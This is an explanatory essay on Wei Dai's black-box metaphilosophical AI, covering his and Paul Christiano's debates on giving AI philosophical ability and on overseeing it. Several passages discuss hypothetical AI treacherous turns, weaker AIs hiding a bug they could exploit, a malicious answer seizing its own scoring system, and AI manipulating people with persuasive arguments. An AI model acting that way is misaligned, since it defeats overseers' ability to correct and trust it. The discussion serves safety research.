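# Wei Dai's Black-Box Metaphilosophical AI: Giving AI Philosophical Ability by Imitating Human Philosophers

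## Why Wei Dai wants AI to do philosophy, and three ways to build it

Black-box metaphilosophical AI is a proposed kind of AI that gets its philosophical ability from human minds, or from models of them, without its builders understanding how the philosophical reasoning works. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how such reasoning works. Wei Dai, who named the idea in 2013, is a computer engineer who developed the Crypto++ cryptographic library and in 1998 proposed b-money, an early design for a digital currency. He has also written for many years about AI safety and decision theory. In June 2026, on the Forethought podcast episode *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he was still discussing whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with questions about the long-run future.

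The idea is one response to what Dai calls the argument from philosophical difficulty:

1. Whether the long-run future goes well depends on answers to questions in ethics, the philosophy of mind, decision theory and epistemology.
2. Humans do not have those answers, and have no agreed method for reaching them.
3. A powerful AI will act on some set of answers anyway, and if they are wrong it could lose most of what the future could hold.
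4. So the AI needs either the right answers or a reliable way of finding them.

Dai gave an early statement of it in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). An AI that reshapes the universe has to know which arrangements of matter are worth bringing about. That is a question for moral philosophy, which depends on the philosophy of mind and metaphysics. The AI also needs decision theory (what makes a choice rational), epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics, or it may keep making the same bad decisions forever. Dai's list has not become much shorter since. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), which lists AI risks that Dai has tried to make easier for others to see, includes probability theory, decision theory, metaethics and metaphilosophy among its philosophical problems.

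One of Dai's examples, from *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), is whether insects belong in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count. If an AI settling other planets wrongly assumes that they don't, it might bring whole ecosystems of suffering animals with it without counting their suffering as a harm. If it makes the opposite mistake, it might give insects resources that should have gone to people. The AI could make either mistake without disobeying anyone or malfunctioning, which is why Dai separates this problem from the narrower one of stopping a particular AI from causing a disaster.

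Dai calls this loss "astronomical waste", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Dai extends to any very large shortfall from the best achievable outcome. One commenter in 2013 objected that the phrase assumes total utilitarianism, the view that more happiness summed over more lives is always better. Dai answered that someone who cares only about preventing suffering needs the same philosophy solved. This seems right, because such a person needs the answer about insects at least as badly. Another commenter would have settled for an AI that looks after Earth and leaves the rest of the universe alone. Dai asked how it would then stop people from, say, running private simulations full of tormented minds. To do that, even this more limited AI would need some account of which simulated minds can suffer.

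Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that anyone had to solve all this soon. He put the chance of a very rapid transition to a world dominated by superhuman AI below 10 per cent, and thought a slower one would leave years for experiment, with AI under human control helping society to prepare. Dai replied that the argument still holds if the transition takes years, because people are not getting better at coordinating fast enough and have not managed even nuclear disarmament, which looks much easier. Christiano's point affects how soon the answers are needed, but it doesn't provide them or a way to find them.

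Dai also allows that any superintelligence might become good at philosophy on its own, which would make a special effort unnecessary, but he sees no way to be confident of this in advance.

### What the builders must know

That leaves the three options of the 2013 post. They differ in how much of the philosophy the builders have to do themselves.

Normative AI is an AI programmed with finished answers to the philosophical problems. For insects, this means that before switching the AI on, the builders would need a theory of which nervous systems have experiences, a rule for weighing an ant's pain against a person's, and a way to add up tiny harms over enormous numbers of animals.

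The builders of a black-box metaphilosophical AI can skip that work. They program the AI to find out what one or more human philosophers would conclude about insects, and to act on the conclusion. They have to decide whom to consult and under what conditions, and make sure that the AI consults them faithfully. But they don't need to know whether insects matter, or even what separates a good argument about insect pain from a bad one, because the AI relies on the philosophers for that.

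White-box metaphilosophical AI runs on an explicit method of doing philosophy that its builders understand. These builders may be just as ignorant about insects, but they must know how to investigate such a question, and know it well enough to write the method down as an algorithm. That includes knowing how much a gut reaction should count against a tidy theory that contradicts it, how to tell when a question rests on a confusion, and when an argument is strong enough to act on.

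The difference matters when the AI reaches a surprising conclusion. One reader of Dai's 2019 post preferred an AI with no philosophical ability, for fear that it would reach some alien conclusion, such as that insects matter more than humans. If a white-box AI reached that conclusion, its builders could trace the reasoning through steps they understood and look for a mistake. The builders of a black-box AI would have to rely on their trust in the philosophers and in the AI's representation of them.

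Dai took the terms "black-box" and "white-box" from software testing. He calls a design black-box when its builders can't see how the philosophical reasoning works, wherever it runs. People now use "black box" differently, for neural networks whose internal workings nobody can read. In the comments on the 2013 post, Christiano asked why people could not simply teach an AI to do philosophy. Dai replied that they could not tell whether it had learned the real thing or a subtly wrong version. Looking inside the AI would help only if they already knew what correct philosophy looks like. So a network that imitated a philosopher would still be a black-box design in Dai's sense, even if engineers could read it perfectly. But Dai was willing to call a system white-box even if it had learned its philosophy from people, provided that its builders had an explicit method to compare it with and had checked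 that the two matched.

Dai said at the outset that a real design might mix the three approaches. For example, builders who partly understand philosophy could use that understanding to guide how their AI learns from philosophers. A commenter suggested a different hybrid, in which a small normative part, reliable enough to prevent an early catastrophe, keeps the AI in check until a metaphilosophical part is ready to take over. The commenter was responding to Dai's main objections to black-box designs, that builders cannot easily test what they do not understand and that the AI may become dangerous before it becomes wise.

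### Why not simply program the answers?

One problem with normative AI is that philosophers have worked on some of the questions involved for centuries without settling them. Dai thinks a worse problem is that the builders would have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI might meet until the end of the universe. They can foresee a few, but they can't list the ones no one has thought of yet. Among those they can foresee, an AI that can copy itself raises puzzles about identity and choice that humans have never had to face in practice. The AI may also discover that the world is made of something quite different from what its programmers assumed, so that their definitions no longer refer to anything. A rule about insects that mentions nervous systems gives no guidance on a simulated beetle.

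Christiano, who defended black-box designs against Dai, agreed with him about normative AI and ranked it by far the worst of the three. It has to work in circumstances nobody anticipated, and a mistake in it might not show until the AI was too powerful to correct. Dai was slightly less critical. He thought builders could eventually become more confident in a normative design than in a black-box one, but this depends heavily on their having unlimited time.

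### The white-box route and Dai's doubts about it

The white-box route avoids the problem of foresight, because a general method can handle questions its authors never imagined. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* Dai called it possibly the most promising of the three, and in the comments he gave a practical reason. Builders could first run the method on a weak computer, then raise its power slowly and watch whether the philosophy improved. They could fix errors while the system was still far too weak to outwit them.

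The approach also has some precedent. Dai points out in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that philosophers once tackled questions about nature one at a time, and that their work on method (what counts as evidence or proof) proved more valuable than their answers. Metaphilosophy would likewise study the method of philosophy itself. For Dai, success would mean that we understand what people do in philosophy at least as well as we now understand what they do in mathematics or science. In an undated forum comment, Dai adds that the account would have to be so convincing that everyone ended up accepting it.

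Kaj Sotala, another commenter in 2013, was unsure whether there is any such method to find, and used population ethics to explain why. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that some innocent-looking assumptions lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, on which a vast population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller and very happy one. Philosophers looked for a way out because this conclusion conflicted with their values, not because it broke a rule of logic. Sotala thinks that philosophy generally works like this, even in epistemology and decision theory, so nobody could write down a method without first writing down human values. White-box AI would then amount to a combination of the other two kinds.

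The objection seems strong against anyone who hopes to derive philosophy from pure reason. It has less force against a method that takes human reactions as data and spells out how to reason from them. A third commenter described the white-box project in roughly those terms, but conceded that human brains would still have to answer some questions, such as what is good. The builders might then understand exactly how the AI reasons about insects and still need people to say whether a beetle's pain matters. This falls well short of the white-box ideal, though it gives the builders more understanding than a pure black box would.

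In 2019 a reader raised a different worry, that programming a skill such as walking is usually harder than exercising it, so philosophers may have to solve many more ordinary problems before anyone can automate philosophy. Dai answered that humans can already do philosophy, though very slowly, and that a general method is sometimes easier to find than the particular answers. For example, a programmer can give an AI a sound decision theory without understanding each decision it will face. Both sides relied mostly on analogies.

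Dai's own doubts are more basic. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), he was encouraged that few people had thought seriously about the subject, because easy discoveries might remain. In 2013 he still said that too few people had tried for anyone to call the problem superhumanly hard, but he saw no visible progress and no clear hint of where to start. He advised making people smarter, for example by embryo selection, before building an AI by any of the three approaches. Making people smarter is ordinary science, which humans are fairly good at and don't have to get right on the first attempt.

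By 2019 Dai described work on metaphilosophy as having a small chance of a large benefit. He did not expect anyone to finish before human-level AI arrived. He wanted to try partly because failure would be evidence of how hard the problem is, which might help persuade people to accept a step as drastic as halting technological progress. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) he admitted that he was making little progress alone and wondered why almost nobody had joined him. When a commenter suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, Dai agreed that this was possible and wished more people would study it.

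### Five routes in 2019

Dai posted a longer list in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* in February 2019. It keeps the three options from 2013, but the black-box option now covers AI that learns philosophical reasoning from humans as well as AI that consults simulated humans. It also adds two routes that don't require anyone to make the AI able to do philosophy in advance.

Under the first of these, humanity stops before taking any irreversible step and spends a very long time working on philosophy. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a period the Long Reflection and thinks it should ideally last thousands of years. Nobody needs a theory of philosophical reasoning for this, because the plan relies on living people using the same poorly understood process that a black-box AI would copy. Dai has grown less comfortable with relying on that process. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026),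 he argues that time alone would not be enough, because humans are bad at philosophy, do not realise how bad, and treat morality partly as a contest for status, so they would have to correct these faults as they went along. Ord replied that he sees this as part of the same project, and pointed to the moral progress that people have made over three thousand years in far worse conditions. Dai also bases his hope on that progress, though he calls it mysterious.

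The other new route is AI that defers to its users. It leaves the philosophy to them and protects those who care about getting it right until they have worked it out. In the comments on the 2013 post, Christiano had argued for something close to this: an AI that acquires resources, avoids anything its user would find terrible and keeps the user in control. Dai replied that everybody else would have one too. Less reflective people would use theirs to develop nanotechnology and more powerful AI, and the careful user would have to keep pace or lose out, and would have less time for philosophy than before. In 2026 he still regarded the belief that obedient AI would be safe enough as one of the over-optimistic half-solutions that humans are prone to.

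## 2013: Using emulated or predicted human philosophers

In 2013 no AI could discuss ethics sensibly, so a black-box design had to rely on human philosophers outside the AI. One way was to define the AI's goal in terms of emulated people. Another was to have the AI predict a living overseer's considered judgement, or to reward the AI based on that judgement. Christiano had proposed designs of both kinds, and he and Dai argued about them at length in the comments on *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*.

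### A goal defined by what emulated people would conclude

Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would find the right goal, instead of stating the goal itself. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to describe one such process exactly enough to write it down as a program. In outline, it goes like this:

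1. Researchers record a person's behaviour in detail, both what the person perceives and what they do in response.
2. They define H as the simplest program that fits the record. H stands in for the person, and it also fixes how the person would respond to things that never came up during the recording.
3. They specify an imaginary environment in which H has enormous computing power and as much time as it needs. H can think, run simulations or design wiser successors.
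4. Once H has decided what is valuable, the whole calculation ends by producing a single number, U.
5. The AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

Nobody has to run this program, because it only has to define a number, just as "the googolth digit of pi" defines a digit that nobody knows.

The AI is asked to raise U, a number determined by a fixed calculation. It can affect U only if H makes the calculation depend on what the AI does. For example, H might spend ten thousand years on insect minds and other open questions, write a rule for scoring possible worlds, simulate the world that contains the AI, and return that world's score. An AI that understood this would expect a higher U if it treated insects as H's rule requires.

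Christiano proposed such an elaborate approach because time was short. People who face a possible catastrophe may do better to concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophy to someone who isn't in a hurry. His proposal was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

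One reader of the essay pointed out that a village fool would make a poor H, and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person would be good enough. Another worried that if U depends on the AI's behaviour, the AI has a reason to steer H towards values that are easy to satisfy. Others answered that H should take no input from the AI until H understands enough to do so safely. That may be good advice, but the builders can't check that H is wise enough to follow it.

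A more obvious worry is that no computer could ever finish the calculation. Christiano answered that the AI only has to reason about how it would probably come out. People can already make reasonable guesses about what H would conclude, so an AI as clever as people could make them too, and could improve them by watching people or asking them questions. *The formal goal is a pointer*, which defends a later, related plan called QACI, similarly argues that the definition only has to point firmly at human values, because a self-improving AI will eventually have a very good model of them anyway. This seems a fair reply to the charge that the goal is uncomputable, but it doesn't help with the period before the AI has such a model, which is the period Dai was worried about. Christiano later doubted that an AI capable of gaining power would necessarily be able to reason about such an abstract definition.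 He also worried that people in circumstances as strange as H's might reach bad conclusions.

### Testing the design before it is too powerful

Besides the general difficulty of testing what nobody understands, Dai objects in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* that Christiano's AI seemed to need superhuman power before it could do any philosophy, a premise that language models have since called into question. If the AI has to invent whole brain emulation and acquire the computers to run it, it will be far more powerful than its builders before it starts on philosophy. The builders will then have no safe way to find out whether its philosophy is any good. Dai also saw no clear reason why the AI wouldn't cause a disaster while it had the power to reshape the world but no settled idea of what was worth doing.

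One commenter thought that dividing the work differently would remove most of this difficulty. The AI would deal with outside threats, while a box of emulated people did the philosophy with as much time as they needed. The AI wouldn't know what its goal amounted to, but it would have reason to protect the goal's definition and get it evaluated, because it couldn't achieve the goal otherwise. The box would contain no new kind of mind, and engineers could test it in the usual way as they developed emulation technology. They could test the AI separately by giving it simpler boxes whose contents they fully understood and checking that it evaluated them correctly. The commenter was less confident about the AI's decision theory, where a mistake would be harder to notice.

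The same commenter suggested writing a reference to the recent state of the Earth into the goal. The commenter thought the AI would probably use the Earth for something else while it still didn't understand its goal, and the reference would give it a reason to record the Earth in detail first. People living on the Earth at the time would still be in danger, which makes Dai's worry about the interval more concrete.

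Dai replied that he had misread the proposal. He had assumed that the AI would develop emulation itself, as in Christiano's version. If people develop it first, they can indeed examine the box before they rely on it. But Dai had once suggested waiting for emulation himself, and someone had persuaded him that brain-inspired AI or low-fidelity emulations would probably come first, so a careful project would arrive too late. The commenter agreed that waiting was risky but saw no realistic plan without emulation. The commenter's answer to the objection about testing therefore works only if emulation, which is difficult to develop, arrives in time.

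Another commenter proposed building several black-box designs and trusting the conclusions they agree on. As the commenter said, this would help to the extent that the designs' mistakes are independent. Engineering errors might be independent, but philosophical errors seem less likely to be, since designs that consult people with similar educations, or copies of one person, would tend to share blind spots.

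### Working for an alien

Christiano's other designs rely on an overseer. In the question-answering version, the AI uses the overseer's past answers and whatever else it can observe to predict what the overseer would say after careful thought. In the reinforcement learning version, the overseer scores some of the AI's actions, and the AI learns to do what would score well. Other AIs help the overseer evaluate each of these actions, and a copy of the AI may argue that the action was a bad idea.

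Dai thought these designs also required a superhuman ability. A human assistant can guess how an employer would judge an argument by thinking about it, because the two have similar minds. An AI with no philosophical ability of its own would instead have to build a model of the overseer from scratch, including the overseer's ability to do philosophy, and then consult the model. An AI too weak to do that would give useless answers, so testing it wouldn't show how safe it would eventually be. An AI strong enough to do it might escape control through a bug the first time anyone switched it on.

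Christiano answered that human-level or even weaker systems would be enough. He asked Dai to imagine being an AI overseen by a superintelligent alien with very different values and philosophical views, and to consider how badly things would go for the alien if Dai sincerely tried to earn a high score. Christiano thought a person in this position could serve the alien's values nearly as well as their own.

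Dai partly agreed. As long as he was less intelligent than the alien, he would probably follow Christiano's advice to gather resources and leave the alien in control of them. The danger would come when the aliens trusted him enough to make him more intelligent than they were. His model of the alien would improve until he thought it was as good as the real alien, and he might then use the resources directly because that was more efficient. This could be disastrous if the model was slightly wrong about some point of alien philosophy. He might also find a flaw in the system and exploit it. The aliens could have learned little about either danger from his earlier good behaviour.

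The thought experiment weakens Dai's claim that the AI needs a full model of its overseer. An assistant can be useful to someone whose philosophy it doesn't share if it asks before doing anything drastic. But such an assistant hands the philosophical questions back to its overseer. Dai wanted an AI that would answer these questions correctly on its own, and he said elsewhere in the thread that an AI that asks its overseer about every ethical question gives little evidence of whether it will.

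### Noticing a flaw before exploiting it

Christiano thought the main question was whether an AI could recognise a flaw slightly before it could exploit it. If a version that is a little less clever, has less time to think, or is more closely supervised can foresee the problem and explain it, the overseers can fix it. He could not think of a flaw that all such versions would miss, though he admitted that this was not much reassurance.

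His example was a bug in the software that displays an AI's answers. A malicious answer could take over the computer and give itself a high score, in the worst case by releasing a destructive program as intelligent as the AI that wrote it. Christiano thought that a slightly weaker AI that had helped design the system would probably notice the bug beforehand. The overseers could also have an equally intelligent AI screen each answer, and allow it to report only whether the answer might be an attack. Even if the attack succeeded, the destructive program would be no more intelligent than the many other AIs around it, which could help contain it.

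This depends on the other AIs staying loyal. In a "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it can win. If the weaker AIs are waiting for the same opportunity, they won't report the bug. Christiano conceded that the question-answering version could fail in this way and was hard to test, but he saw no reason to expect it from the reinforcement-learning version. He regarded this as the crux. Dai gave no specific reason to expect it either, but he said that failures involving large amounts of computing power can easily be catastrophic, and that he distrusted theoretical arguments to the contrary, whatever the design.

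Christiano was more systematic about the case in which the assistant misunderstands the alien's values. A catastrophic plan would get a very low score, so a sensible assistant would choose a cautious plan and explain why. For it to act rashly anyway, something else must have gone wrong:

- the aliens can't recognise the catastrophe when they evaluate the plan;
- the cautious plan really is worse, by the aliens' own considered judgement;
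- the aliens won't accept a sound argument for caution; or
- the reasoning is mistaken, or the assistant fails to see it.

Dai considered the possibility that caution really is worse because of competition. But for philosophical mistakes, the aliens' ability to recognise a catastrophe looks like the weakest point. An overseer who wrongly believes that insects don't matter will give the top score to a plan that ignores them, however cautious the AI is. Christiano's argument works much better for plans that would horrify the overseer than for plans the overseer wrongly finds acceptable.

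### What caution would cost

Dai suggested that if similar AIs had many owners, each owner might do better by letting their AI take risks, although everyone would be worse off than if nobody had built one. Christiano thought this depended on how much caution reduced productivity, and guessed about 1 per cent or less. At that rate, reckless projects that began with 10 per cent of the world's economy would have only about 11 per cent by the time the economy had grown a thousandfold. Small taxes, audits and a reluctance to trade with reckless projects could offset this gain. He called all this wild speculation.

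Dai thought 1 per cent was far too low. If an AI invented an improvement to itself, a reckless overseer would install it at once, while a cautious one would ask for an explanation that a human could follow, which might take more work to produce than the invention. Christiano replied that the overseer could ask for explanations only rarely. If an explanation takes a hundred times as much work as the project, but the overseer demands one in only 1 case out of 10,000, the average overhead is 1 per cent. Dai objected that the AI would still have to predict, every time, whether it could persuade the overseer if asked. Christiano thought the AI could usually choose a good action and work out the arguments later, in the few cases where somebody checked.

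Dai and Christiano also disagreed about how often the AI would need advice on ethics. Dai expected it to need advice constantly, because even acquiring resources involves ethical choices, such as how hard to bargain, how fast to use up natural resources, and how much animal suffering to accept. An AI might also want to create many smaller AIs and train them with negative feedback. If its overseer isn't sure whether negative feedback harms them, the AI has to hold back, while a rival with a less scrupulous overseer does not. The more complicated the overseer's ethical views, the greater this handicap. Christiano replied that with the policies available today, about a dozen questions would be enough to get well over 99 per cent of the value he could hope for, from his own perspective. He thought even a billion questions might be manageable, though answering them would become a major human occupation.

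"From his own perspective" is an important qualifier. A dozen answers may well be enough for an AI to learn what Christiano now thinks. But Dai objected that overseers don't have the answers to these questions, or at least shouldn't be confident in the ones they have, so an AI could follow all twelve faithfully and still be wrong about insects.

The exchange ended without agreement. Dai remained very reluctant to give a black-box design superhuman abilities, even if it had passed every test at lower power, and thought only time pressure could justify doing so. Christiano agreed that without time pressure people should not use AI at all, and should think unaided for a very long time. He also accepted that a black-box design brings nobody much closer to solving the philosophical problems, and compared it to making people smarter, which seemed to him the right thing to do for now. He thought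 the arguments favoured black-box designs because nobody had yet argued that another kind of system could work. He ended the thread about costs by asking whether Dai thought hard ethical questions were already that important or expected them to multiply, and Dai did not answer.

### Whether a white-box design could avoid all this

Kaj Sotala objects that philosophical judgements, such as the rejection of the Repugnant Conclusion, rest on human values. This matters for testing too, because if he is right, a white-box design may still have to consult human minds, in which case Dai's worries would also apply to it.

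Sotala supported the objection in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* with the Ugly Duckling theorem, a result about classification, quoting a 1974 discussion by Watanabe. If you count every possible property equally, any two different objects share as many properties as any other two. A whale is then no more like an elephant than like a fish. A zoologist groups it with the elephant and someone classifying industries groups it with the fish because they care about different properties. Likewise, whether a beetle's reaction to injury is the same kind of thing as human pain depends on which similarities count, and logic alone can't decide which ones do.

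The theorem shows that a method of philosophy needs some ranking of properties by importance. It doesn't show that this ranking has to come from a complete account of human values, or that nobody could write it down. Sotala himself suggested looking for it by identifying the learning mechanisms that evolution gave humans, working out what each one was for, and building mechanisms that draw similar inferences.

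## 2019: Training a model on what philosophers say and write

AI developers could also train a model to imitate what philosophers say and write, hoping that it learns the reasoning as well as the words. This would be a way to get philosophical ability without understanding philosophy or emulating a brain. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai doubted that it could work without a better understanding of philosophy, based on his account of what philosophy is for and how it proceeds.

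### Philosophy as a response to unfamiliar cases

Dai sees philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. Such questions often arise from distributional shift, when a system faces situations unlike those it learned from. Dai says a machine-learning system applies its training anyway in these situations and gives more or less random answers. People make the same mistake, but sometimes they notice that a case is strange, feel confused, and stop to think. Dai regards this thinking as philosophy, and believes it may let people extend their ideas to new cases in a principled way.

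A commenter on one of Dai's earlier posts thought that reflection was the dangerous part. A grand theory of society may imply that someone should kill a whole class of people, even though that person instinctively feels this is wrong. Dai asked the commenter to imagine a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut it down? Does saving the game first make it all right, even if the player never means to resume it? What if an identical copy is running on the same computer? People's instincts developed in a world with nothing like this. Always leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. Dai accepted part of the commenter's point and concluded that instinct and explicit reasoning should check each other.

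Confusion may not be hard to build into a machine. Another commenter described a gambler who has seen a coin land heads a thousand times and then sees it land tails. The gambler becomes less certain about the coin, feels confused, and bets differently until they learn more. A program that keeps track of probabilities can do the same. But the gambler knows they can learn more by tossing the coin again, while the player with the sentient creatures has no such test.

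Philosophy may be able to handle any kind of problem, but it is extremely slow. Dai thinks that a person working alone has little chance of reaching justified confidence on many philosophical questions in a lifetime. He uses this slowness to explain why unfamiliar situations remain dangerous even though people seem to have a general way of dealing with them.

### Answers that may still change

Dai contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end an argument, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing mistakes. As one commenter explained, each step of a proof follows from agreed axioms, so it is quick to check. Someone may later find a reason to reject a step in a philosophical argument, and someone else may then find a flaw in that reason. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical question.

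If so, methods that train AI through debate, where two AIs argue and a human judges, may have a problem. Dai worried that such methods might speed up the kinds of work that a few rounds of debate can settle more than they speed up philosophy. People would then get powerful new technology sooner without getting any better at deciding what to do with it.

Dai also compares philosophy to a General Turing Machine, a kind of idealised computer that Jürgen Schmidhuber formalised in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). It can change what it has already written, unlike the machines in most earlier work on the subject, which write their output one symbol at a time and can't revise it. Its output converges to a string *x* if, for every *n*, there is some time after which the first *n* symbols always match those of *x*. That time may be impossible to calculate in advance.

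One of Schmidhuber's examples is a machine that has to say whether some program will ever stop. No ordinary algorithm can answer this for every program. A General Turing Machine can do it as follows:

1. Write 0, meaning that the program never stops.
2. Run the program.
3. If the program stops, change the 0 to 1.

The machine changes its answer at most once and always ends up with the right one. But someone who sees a 0 can't tell whether it is final, because the program might run forever or stop a minute later.

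Dai thinks philosophy is much like this. People keep revising their answers in response to new arguments, and never really know when they have reached the correct one. A commenter gave the example of knowledge, which philosophers took to mean justified true belief for some 2,300 years until Edmund Gettier found counterexamples. Shortly before Gettier, how long that definition had lasted would have looked like good evidence that it was final.

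By definition, a General Turing Machine that solves a problem must eventually reach the right answer, but nobody has shown that human philosophy does. It might settle on a wrong answer or never settle. There is no general test for this, because Schmidhuber proved that no General Turing Machine can determine, for every program, whether its output will settle. If such a machine existed, someone could use it to build another that settled exactly when the first predicted that it wouldn't. The proof doesn't prevent anyone from working out what a particular program will do, so it doesn't show that we can't know whether human philosophy will settle.

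### Protecting the process or copying it

Dai says that if a General Turing Machine were the only way to solve some very important problems, its owners should try to find out how it works and make many copies, which for philosophy is the white-box route. If they couldn't, they should protect the machine so that it can keep running. For philosophy, this could mean stopping technological progress, by global agreement or through one group powerful enough to impose it. It could also mean giving AIs goals that depend on the conclusions of simulated humans in a safe virtual environment, as in the emulation designs of 2013. These measures would require sacrifices or be difficult, but they would preserve the original process and whatever chance it had of reaching the right answers.

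The other stopgap is to train a model on the machine's observable behaviour, including any working notes that people can read. For philosophy, the training data would be books, papers, drafts and recorded debates. Dai objects that the machine may have hidden state, which shapes what it does later but doesn't appear in the record. He also objects that unless the builders already understand the machine, they have no good way to check that the copy will end up with the same answers.

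An invented example illustrates both problems. Suppose a philosopher believes that insects feel no pain. The philosopher defends this view against the first two good objections in much the same words, but always gives it up after a third. The builders have records of 10,000 debates with the philosopher, none with more than two objections. They train an imitator on 9,000 of them, and it learns to defend the view every time. It gets every answer right when they test it on the other 1,000, but in any debate with three or more good objections, it will still defend the view after the philosopher would have given it up.

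An imitator that gave way after the third objection would get the same perfect score, and so would one that gave way after the tenth. More debates of the same length wouldn't help the builders choose between them. A single longer debate would, but they would have to know that length mattered. Nobody knows which experiences would change real philosophers' minds, or whether the important changes would take a few hours or several generations.

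The example makes hidden state look easier to learn than it may be. The philosopher is in effect counting objections, and anyone who reads the whole transcript can count them too. A model could probably learn the rule from a record that included some longer debates. Learning would be harder if the philosopher's mind changed because of a private doubt or an unrecorded conversation. Dai's objection is therefore strongest where the record leaves out the causes of a change of mind or ends before the change happens.

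Checking philosophical answers is still difficult. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog is fairly hopeful about AI philosophers, but thinks the biggest part of the challenge is that people generally can't verify such answers.

### Proposing, evaluating and changing one's mind

To show what an imitator would have to learn, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- **A:** proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, with some more likely to occur to the reasoner than others;
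- **B:** evaluating the ideas and arguments that already exist;
- **C:** updating some hidden state, in response to past arguments, which changes how the reasoner does A and B.

For example, a philosopher might think of comparing a beetle's reaction to injury with a lobster's (A), and decide that the comparison is fairly convincing (B). Later, the philosopher realises that they had dismissed insects mainly because insects are small and have no facial expressions. From then on, they trust their first impressions of strange animals less and look for different kinds of evidence (C). The philosopher's writing might include the comparison and the verdict, but little about the change in how they think.

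B looks like the easiest part to learn. Builders could show people many arguments, record how convincing they find each one, and train a model to predict the scores. They could then leave out A and C, and have a standard optimisation algorithm search for the highest-scoring arguments. Dai says this is tempting and has some chance of working, perhaps with precautions against arguments that exploit mistakes in the model. But he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out A and C wouldn't lead to disaster, especially in the long run.

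Part of the danger is that the model learns to judge arguments that people thought of, while a powerful search can go through a vast number of others. The model may be accurate on the arguments people thought of, but the search will favour any argument that the model overrates. An argument the search selects may be very good, or it may be rated highly only because of a gap in the model's training.

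Without C, even a perfect model of B would only capture how people judge arguments now, and the AI would never learn to judge them differently. If today's philosophers give too much weight to an animal's size, the AI would keep doing so however many arguments it considered, though those arguments could still change its conclusions about insects.

Dai thinks that A and C may be impossible for machine learning to capture. For A, he says there is too little training data. Although there is a lot of written philosophy, most of it discusses ideas that somebody else had first, and A is about having new ones. For C, the problem is again that the relevant state is hidden.

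### Checking models against each other

One commenter on the 2019 post doubted that anyone could ever know they had solved metaphilosophy, and proposed a more practical approach. Builders could keep making better models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with each other, with human reasoning held back from the training data, and with groups of people thinking under protected conditions. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could choose an action that most of the models rated as good.

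The models wouldn't all have to give the same answer, as long as each found the chosen answer acceptable and not disastrous. One model might value a beetle's interests at a thousandth of a person's and another at a millionth, but both might accept a plan to settle another planet without bringing any beetles. The commenter was optimistic that this would produce something good fairly early, but admitted that this might be wishful thinking.

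Dai replied that people could easily miss an error because they didn't know to test for it. All the models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that people may not have realised exist. The imitators in the invented example would pass the commenter's test, since they agree with each other and with every debate held back from training. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, mentioned a similar problem with image recognition in another discussion with Dai. He said that images designed to fool one neural network tend to fool networks with different designs too, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. The speakers on a 2026 episode of the Forethought podcast also discussed looking for convergence, and its host, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

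Dai thought the commenter's approach could turn out well but was much riskier than either understanding philosophy properly or protecting a group of human thinkers. For the group, he imagined some of the best AI researchers and philosophers working in a safe place, with no time pressure and the freedom to delegate questions to other reasoning processes. The commenter didn't think anyone knew how to specify such a process and be completely confident in the result. Dai hadn't worked out the details either, but he didn't expect this to be hugely difficult. He may have been too optimistic, because the plan includes finding the right rules for how the members deal with each other, and Dai has since emphasised how much people use moral argument to compete for status.

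Builders who properly understood philosophy could check an imitator against that understanding, but the commenter who had compared automating philosophy with automating walking doubted that they could have it early enough. The commenter argued that people can't know a certain computation would solve a hard philosophical problem unless they already know a great deal about that problem or similar ones. In the most hopeful story the commenter could think of, philosophers first make a lot of progress on ordinary problems, then notice that a few techniques, such as translating a problem into a standard form, produced many of the solutions, and finally find reasons to expect these techniques to work on new problems.

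Dai thought his position and the commenter's were close, but gave more weight to other ways it could happen, such as finding a general method first. But if the commenter is right, people would get a reliable test for imitators only after human philosophers had done much of the work.

### Weaknesses a copy would inherit

An imitator could also fail by accurately copying human weaknesses. Dai suspects that people behave sensibly only in a small and hard-to-define range of situations, and badly in many of those just outside it. He compares this with adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a machine-learning system to make mistakes, such as a slightly altered image that a network misidentifies. Human equivalents might include extremely persuasive but wrong arguments, or entertainment far more addictive than today's video games. A faithful copy of a person would be vulnerable to the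 same things, and an AI could test millions of arguments on the copy before showing one to a real person.

This could happen without bad intentions. An AI trying to find out what someone most wants may end up searching for whatever gets the strongest reaction from them. Dai also worries about deliberate manipulation because it is easy to train for. The manipulator only has to check whether the target now believes or does what it wanted. To defend someone, an AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear rule for that. Cutting off all contact would block manipulators, but it would also stop the person from learning from others.

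Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. People can reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their knowledge, which should help them notice when something is trying to fool them. Dai answered that instinct and explicit reasoning can both be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe. He said human manipulators have exploited this, with Nazism and cults as possible examples, and that a much more powerful AI would probably do it better. Shah agreed on balance that wrong but extremely persuasive arguments probably exist. He added that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one humans evolved in, so its weakness was less obvious than that of neural networks.

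### Idealised humans as a safeguard

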